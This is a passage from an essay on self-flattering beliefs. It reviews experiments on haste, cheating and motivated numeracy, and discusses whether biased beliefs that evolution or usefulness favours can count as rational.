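Economists and psychologists have run far more experiments on whether haste makes people cheat. In Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, participants rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and earned more for reporting a higher number. In one experiment they rolled three times and had to report the first roll. Honest reports would average 3.5, while reports of the highest of the three rolls would average 4.96. Hurried participants reported higher numbers than those with plenty of time.

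Each of the two experiments had only 72 participants. With 36 honest people in each group, the averages would differ by 0.8 or more by chance about one time in twenty. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, disputed the conclusion, and Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, replied that the new findings supported it. Other researchers repeated the second experiment with 428 people and again with 297. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either repeat, and the results of the first were 16 times more probable if haste had no effect than if it had one.

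*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. Each experiment tried to make some people rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them or tiring them out. When cheating harmed nobody in particular, such as when the money came from a research budget, intuition raised the odds of cheating by 46%. If 40% of people would cheat after thinking about it, about 49% would cheat on impulse. When another participant would lose the money, intuition made no clear difference. Köbis and colleagues suggest that an impulse to take the money and an impulse to spare other people cancel out.

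Only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure, and seven used mental load. The largest group, 30 experiments, wore out people's self-control first, but later large replications have cast doubt on whether that method works. In the seven most precise experiments, intuition made people cheat less when someone else would lose, but that finding comes from four experiments, all by Valerio Capraro and his colleagues.

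Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, checked 286 statistical tests in 99 articles from across the field. He estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again in exact repeats of the studies. Roughly two-thirds of the published tests were significant, but he estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would be. Many nonsignificant results were probably never published.

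Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Köbis's explanation in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*. They had 764 people in China roll dice on their phones, and they decided on their main analysis in advance.

| Share who cheated | Had 13 seconds | Had no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant would lose money | 31% | 29% |
| Nobody in particular would lose | 23% | 20% |

Haste made no detectable difference, and people cheated more when it would harm another participant, the reverse of what Köbis's explanation suggests. Sharing a pot of money may have made the task feel like a contest. But when cheating would harm nobody in particular, the margin of error on the effect of haste runs from 28% lower odds of cheating to 90% higher. That range includes Köbis's figure of 46% higher odds, so the experiment can't rule it out. The time limit was also mild, since people without one took only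 about four seconds longer.

We would learn little about self-flattery even from a clear result, because someone who rolls a two and reports a five knows what he rolled. He is lying, but he holds no false belief, whereas the student who blames the examiner believes his excuse.

### Clever people and their own side

According to Kunda, people have to build a case for what they want to believe, so those who are better at this might end up more biased. Dan Kahan and three colleagues tested this in a 2017 paper with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw these results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

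| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream did harm, since 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who did not. Seeing this requires comparing the rows, because the largest number alone makes the cream look effective. People who were good with numbers got the right answer more often, as one would expect.

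Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and Kahan's team varied which conclusion the numbers supported. In this version, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among the less numerate, people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if it didn't. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points. Kahan's team called this pattern motivated numeracy.

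In this task, people reached the wrong answer at a glance, not by thinking it through. Numerate people who liked that answer apparently saw no reason to check it, while those who disliked it checked and found the mistake. The bias was in when people chose to think, so someone with no time to check could not have shown it.

Kahan had found a similar pattern with a test of reflection that uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, says that more reflective people were more biased in judging evidence that favoured or threatened their ideology.

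The numeracy result has been hard to replicate. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure in 2017, though a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) is harder to dismiss, because it was large enough to detect an effect of the original size and found none. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues found that people misread migration figures to suit their views, but numerate people did so no more than others. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large sample drawn to represent the American public.

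How biased people's judgment is may depend on the topic. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. On some topics, though, people with higher ability were more biased, and bias was greater on more complex topics.

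### Making people think again

Clever people differ from others in education, interests and knowledge, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of thinking itself. Experimenters can instead vary how much people think.

In 2020, Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked 1,635 Americans to judge whether news headlines were accurate, first in a hurry while remembering something else, then again with as much time as they liked. With more time, people believed fewer false headlines but no fewer true ones. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed the same, though it should have widened if people used the extra thought to defend their party.

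Swedish researchers gave 1,211 people tables like Kahan's to read, allowing some of them 45 seconds per table and the rest unlimited time. One table showed that crime had fallen in places that took in refugees, and people who thought of themselves as Swedes first were 14 points less likely to read it correctly than people who thought of themselves as world citizens. Another showed that companies with gender quotas had done worse, and supporters of equality were 13 points less likely to read it correctly. Hurried people made more mistakes on both tables, but the gaps between the camps hardly changed, and if anything narrowed slightly. People who were better with numbers showed a smaller gap on refugees and a larger one on quotas.

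Bago, Rand and Pennycook found that thinking more about arguments on climate change brought people's judgments of them closer to what they already believed about the climate. It didn't strengthen the effect of party once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. An unbiased person would also trust an argument less if it contradicted what she had good reason to believe.

So in politics, haste makes people less accurate but not noticeably more partisan. This may not hold for judgments about oneself. A voter can take her first answer from her party, but nobody can give the student a ready answer about whether they revised enough. The voter also loses almost nothing personally by misreading a table about refugees, whereas the student may fail the resit.

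### A quick answer and a slow defence

The evidence on self-image fits a mixture of the two views better than either alone. Paulhus's and Swann's experiments suggest that people's first answer about themselves tends to be favourable. Slower thinking sometimes corrects that answer and sometimes defends it. Haste could not have produced two of the findings. Debaters moved towards their assigned side after 15 minutes of looking for arguments, and Zimmermann's participants accepted bad news about their IQ at first but held a better opinion of themselves a month later.

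Haste may keep people from checking a flattering first answer, but it doesn't explain why that answer is flattering. The reason may be practice, since people spend much of their lives describing themselves favourably to others. If so, the tendency could be learned, even if the wish for approval behind it is inherited.

Whether thinking corrects a self-flattering belief or defends it should depend on how easily a person can explain away bad news. In the student's case, the dividing line was a third of his bad results. Coutts and colleagues found that people updated their beliefs with a bias when they could blame a teammate, but not when the only other influence was random. The same quiz could test the effect of haste. Some participants would have a teammate and others would not, and half of each group would have to judge their own ability within a few seconds. Haste should make people without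 a teammate judge themselves more favourably, and people with one less favourably, because they would have no time to think of blaming the teammate.

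## Does usefulness make a biased belief rational?

A student who blames the examiner may revise harder for the resit and keep his friends' good opinion, but neither benefit is evidence that the paper was unfair. Philosophers therefore judge beliefs by two standards. Epistemic rationality is believing what the evidence supports, and practical rationality is doing what serves one's own aims. If the evidence supports a 40% chance of passing and the student believes his chance is 70%, his belief is epistemically irrational, but it is still useful if he wants to pass and it makes him work.

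Fitness is a separate standard, which can conflict with both accuracy and getting what one wants. A woman who wants no children and takes a contraceptive pill every day may have accurate beliefs and get what she wants, but she leaves fewer descendants. *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001) discusses a similar distinction by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West between evolutionary and normative rationality. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* describes animals that sometimes try poorer sources of food to find out whether conditions have changed. Their choices look inconsistent by the rules of economics, but the habit helps them survive. Consistency doesn't guarantee survival either, since an animal that always chose the least nourishing food would be consistent but would starve.

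### The argument from good design

Some researchers think psychologists have been too quick to treat biases as signs of irrationality. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, examine their case, the ecological defence of human reasoning. Its evolutionary version has three premises:

1. The bias raised our ancestors' fitness.
2. What raised their fitness is good design.
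3. A person whose reasoning is well designed is not irrational.

It follows that a person with such a bias is not irrational. Haselton and colleagues come close to this argument when they call the mind "adaptively rational", meaning well designed for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly. Polonioli, in *Evolution, Rationality, and Coherence Criteria*, considers a stronger argument, that evolution gives us reason to think human reasoning is largely accurate. He notes that people who try to reconcile this argument with the experimental findings usually either attribute the conflict to artificial laboratory conditions or question the argument's biology.

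For self-flattering beliefs, even the first premise is uncertain, because researchers have measured happiness, marks and popularity but hardly ever the number of descendants. If we grant it, the second premise raises the question of who benefits from the design. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, and this can harm the individual who carries them. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a bee whose sting helps to protect sisters who share many of its genes but kills the bee itself.

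A tendency that helps people pass on their genes can also work against their own interests. Many people would rather have $10 today than $12 tomorrow. Haselton and colleagues explain that taking less now makes sense for an animal that may not live to collect more later. Some parasitic wasps, for example, lay more eggs in poor sites when falling air pressure signals a dangerous storm. In one experiment, men became more impatient for money after seeing attractive women, perhaps because this prepared them to pursue a mate. This impatience would hurt a man who is saving for a house, even if it once helped men have more children. Haselton and colleagues accept that what helped our ancestors reproduce often conflicts with how we want to live.

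### Who deserves the credit

The third premise treats a person as rational because selection gave him a useful mind. Boudry and colleagues call this a locus shift because it applies a judgment about the evolutionary process to the person. Our ancestors may have lost more by overlooking real causes than by imagining false ones, so selection may have favoured minds that see causes too readily. A man who stays at home because a black cat crossed his path still has no good reason to think the cat will bring him bad luck.

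Some cicadas emerge every 17 years. The interval is a good one because 17 is a prime number, but we don't credit cicadas with arithmetic. A predator with a five-year cycle would coincide with them only once in 85 years. If they emerged every 15 years, the predator could meet them every time.

A driver who fastens her seatbelt deserves credit because she knows that a crash is unlikely but wearing the belt is very little trouble. Similarly, George Clooney in McKay and Efferson's example approaches every woman because he thinks a 2% chance is worth taking. Another man might do the same because he thinks he is irresistible. Both may benefit equally, but only Clooney's belief is reasonable.

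In many cases, people deserve neither credit nor blame for using a simple rule. A fielder catches a ball by running so that the angle at which he sees it stays constant. Most fielders don't know they do this, and they are poor at predicting where a ball will land if they have to stand still. Boudry and colleagues think the words "rational" and "irrational" don't apply to people acting on autopilot. People earn credit for using a simple rule if they have some idea of why it works and can drop it when it doesn't suit the situation.

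The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have claimed that specialised ways of thinking can be "better than rational". In *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay reply with an analogy. An engineer has to build robots that will survive on a distant planet. She studies the planet and gives them a few simple rules that work there. The robots do well without understanding anything, but she needed logic and statistics to choose the rules. Natural selection has a similar effect without calculating anything, because it keeps only the rules that suit the places where a species has lived. The success of those rules is therefore no evidence against logic or probability theory. We need both to explain why the rules work, whether or not they are accurate, and where they will fail.

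### Where the defence works

In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Between 80% and 90% of people chose the second answer. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

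The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks most of these people understood the question differently from how the researchers meant it. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, and listeners normally assume that a speaker who describes Linda at length wants them to use the description. When researchers asked how many of a group of women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and feminists, people did much better. Psychologists still dispute how much of the error this rewording removes.

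Boudry and colleagues find this kind of defence convincing because it gives the participants themselves a good reason for their answer and doesn't depend on our ancestors. The rule about probability also still holds, since people who were judging plausibility had not broken it. The same defence works for the student if he usually does badly only on unfair exam papers, because his suspicion is then reasonable. It doesn't work if he has remembered one odd question and forgotten the evenings when he didn't revise.

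### Replies that claim less

Haselton and colleagues could give up the third premise and keep most of their position. They accept comparing people's judgments with logic or accuracy, but object to concluding from the errors that the mind is deeply flawed. This objection is a reasonable defence of the mind's design, but the student's belief is still as badly supported as before.

Another defence is that nobody can weigh all the evidence about everything, and it seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what they can't. Polonioli writes in *Reconsidering the normative argument from bounded rationality* that commentators have generally found this argument unconvincing, though he thinks its supporters meant something closer to adaptive rationality. The argument excuses only errors that people can't avoid. In Zimmermann's experiment, people were less biased about their IQ results when they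 had an incentive to be accurate, so at least some of them could probably have done better without one.

### A false belief that leads to knowledge

In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti defends some irrational beliefs as "epistemically innocent", meaning that they bring a significant benefit to a person's pursuit of knowledge that she could not otherwise have had. She adapts the idea from law, where an act that would normally be an offence can be acceptable if it prevents serious harm, as when a woman hits a man who is about to stab her.

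Her example is a speaker who thinks she is brilliant, although her past talks give her no reason to. Without this belief, she would be too nervous to face her audience, so she would never hear its comments and learn from them. The student's inflated belief might also qualify if it is the only thing that makes him revise and he learns some maths as a result, but not if it only cheers him up.

An innocent belief is still irrational. Bortolotti discusses a difficulty raised by the philosopher Anne Meylan, that we can't weigh a belief's lack of evidence against the good it does. The speaker may learn a lot from her audience, but she still has no grounds for thinking she is brilliant. If a better-supported belief would also get her on stage, she should hold that one, just as the woman should stop her attacker without violence if she can.

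This condition rules out more beliefs than it may seem to. The speaker might calm her nerves by reflecting that one poor talk does little harm and that the comments will be useful, both of which may be true. The student might revise because he knows that he will fail if he doesn't. McKay and Efferson asked what prevents selection from producing accurate beliefs, and here we have to ask what prevents the person from relying on one. Fear might, but we would need experiments to find out, and in the example we only assume that it does.

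*Motivated Irrationality, Epistemic Innocence, White Ignorance* objects on moral grounds that some beliefs involved in white ignorance would count as epistemically innocent under Bortolotti's definition, although they are standard examples of unjust belief. White ignorance is the philosopher Charles Mills's term for white people's failure to see racial injustice, which can be convenient for them. The paper proposes adding a condition that takes the community into account. Self-serving beliefs often raise the same problem. The car seller who convinces himself that his gearbox is sound also misleads the buyer, so counting only the seller's gains leaves out much of the harm.

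### When the costs have changed

A bias that helped our ancestors can harm us if the harm done by the two errors has changed. Evolutionary psychologists call this mismatch. Haselton and colleagues point out that we fear snakes far more readily than cars or obesity, which are much more likely to kill us.

The hunter in the earlier example loses 1 unit if he makes a wasted trip and 20 if he misses an animal, so he should set out whenever his chance of success is above about 5%. Selection could have made him do this by distorting his belief, if he tries only when success seems more likely than not but his optimism multiplies the odds by 20. Now suppose his descendant inherits this optimism and wants to open a restaurant, where success is again worth 20 but failure loses savings worth 10. He should open it only if his chance of success is above one third, but his optimism would lead him to try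 at anything above about 5%.

| | Hunter | Restaurant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if he tries and fails | 1 | 10 |
| Gain if he succeeds | 20 | 20 |
| Chance above which he should try | 5% | 33% |
| Chance above which he does try | 5% | 5% |
| Real chance in this case | 10% | 20% |
| Chance he believes he has | 69% | 83% |
| Average result of trying | gains 1.1 | loses 4 |

The old threshold now loses money, and working out how much he would lose by failing won't lead him to correct it, because he thinks he has an 83% chance of success and so expects to gain 15 units on average. If he had inherited accurate beliefs and a taste for long shots instead, he could see that the restaurant was a bad bet as soon as he noticed that failure had become more expensive. This is a practical reason to prefer an accurate belief with a bold policy, even when a false belief once led to the same behaviour.

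If bankruptcy law instead reduced his loss from failure to 2 units, he should try whenever his chance of success was above 9%, and he would gain 2.4 units on average from the same restaurant.

Many roulette players think that a number is due if it hasn't come up for a while, a mistake called the gambler's fallacy. Pinker defends this way of thinking outside casinos, because many natural events become more likely the longer they take to arrive. After five days of rain, for example, a sunny spell may be due. A roulette wheel has no such pattern. On a wheel with 37 numbers, a player loses an average of 2.7% of his stake whichever number he picks, so the fallacy harms him only if it makes him bet more or play for longer.

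Boudry and colleagues think someone who meets a strange machine that produces black and white balls may reasonably look for a pattern. An experienced gambler who has studied the wheel and still thinks a number is due is irrational. Both inherited the same habit of looking for patterns, but they have different evidence.

Optimism about illness may also be more harmful than it used to be, because someone who can get a vaccine or work from home loses more by underestimating a disease than someone who has no way to avoid it. Bortolotti's *Optimism ignorance or hope* reports that at the end of January 2020, leading epidemiologists predicted that COVID-19 could infect 40% to 70% of the world's population. In February, people in many European countries thought their own risk was about 1%. These figures may not be comparable, since some people may have been thinking only of the next few weeks.

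### Choosing to believe something false

If a flattering belief can be useful, a person might want to adopt one deliberately. The student in Bénabou and Tirole's model, who puts off revising, gains 2 units by believing that her chance of passing is 85% when it is really 60%. If her real chance is 30%, the same belief loses her 1 unit. To decide whether the belief is safe, she has to know her real chance, and once she knows it, she will find it hard to believe anything else. Similarly, Boudry and colleagues' gamblers who understand the wheel may still feel that a number is due, but they can no longer bet on it in good faith. If the student manages to forget the truth, she can't tell when the belief has stopped being useful.

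Natural selection avoids this difficulty because it can favour a useful false belief without the believer having to work out that the belief is useful. In the robot analogy, the engineer knows what the planet is like, and the robots don't need to. A person who chooses her own false belief has to know the truth, as the engineer does, while believing something false, as the robots do.

She might reply that she doesn't need to know her own chance, only how students like her usually do. If half of them have a 60% chance and half have a 30% chance, believing 85% gains them 0.5 units on average. The belief helps on average as long as more than a third of them have the 60% chance. But she could do better by finding out her real chance and, if it was 60%, promising a friend that she would revise. Students like her would then gain 1 unit on average, without having to believe anything false.

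Sceptics say that optimists respond badly to criticism and underestimate threats. One answer is that optimism helps as long as it distorts reality only a little. Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, suggests instead that optimistic beliefs help people reach their goals when they support agency, the capacity to pursue those goals. Such beliefs make people feel that they are competent and that their goals are desirable and attainable. Her *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* (2025) again argues that irrational beliefs can help us act.

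A smoker who thinks he is unlikely to get lung cancer and a woman who thinks she can stop her breast cancer from coming back may both be too optimistic. But his belief gives him a reason to go on smoking, while hers may lead her to exercise and keep her appointments. Judging beliefs by what they lead people to do is practical, because people can often see this without knowing exactly how false a belief is. They still need to know whether what they are doing works, though. If the woman's confidence led her to rely on a special diet and refuse treatment, she would feel just as capable and be in more danger.

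Holding some hopeful beliefs makes them true. Suppose a speaker has an 80% chance of giving a good talk tonight if she expects to do well, and a 30% chance if she expects to freeze. Whichever of these chances she believes she has, she will be right. She can choose the hopeful belief without going against the evidence, provided she knows that her confidence has this effect.

This works only when believing raises the real chance to the level the person believes. The student who thought he had a 70% chance raised his real chance only to 55%, so he was still wrong. It also works only for predictions, because confidence may improve his resit but can't change whether the first paper was fair.
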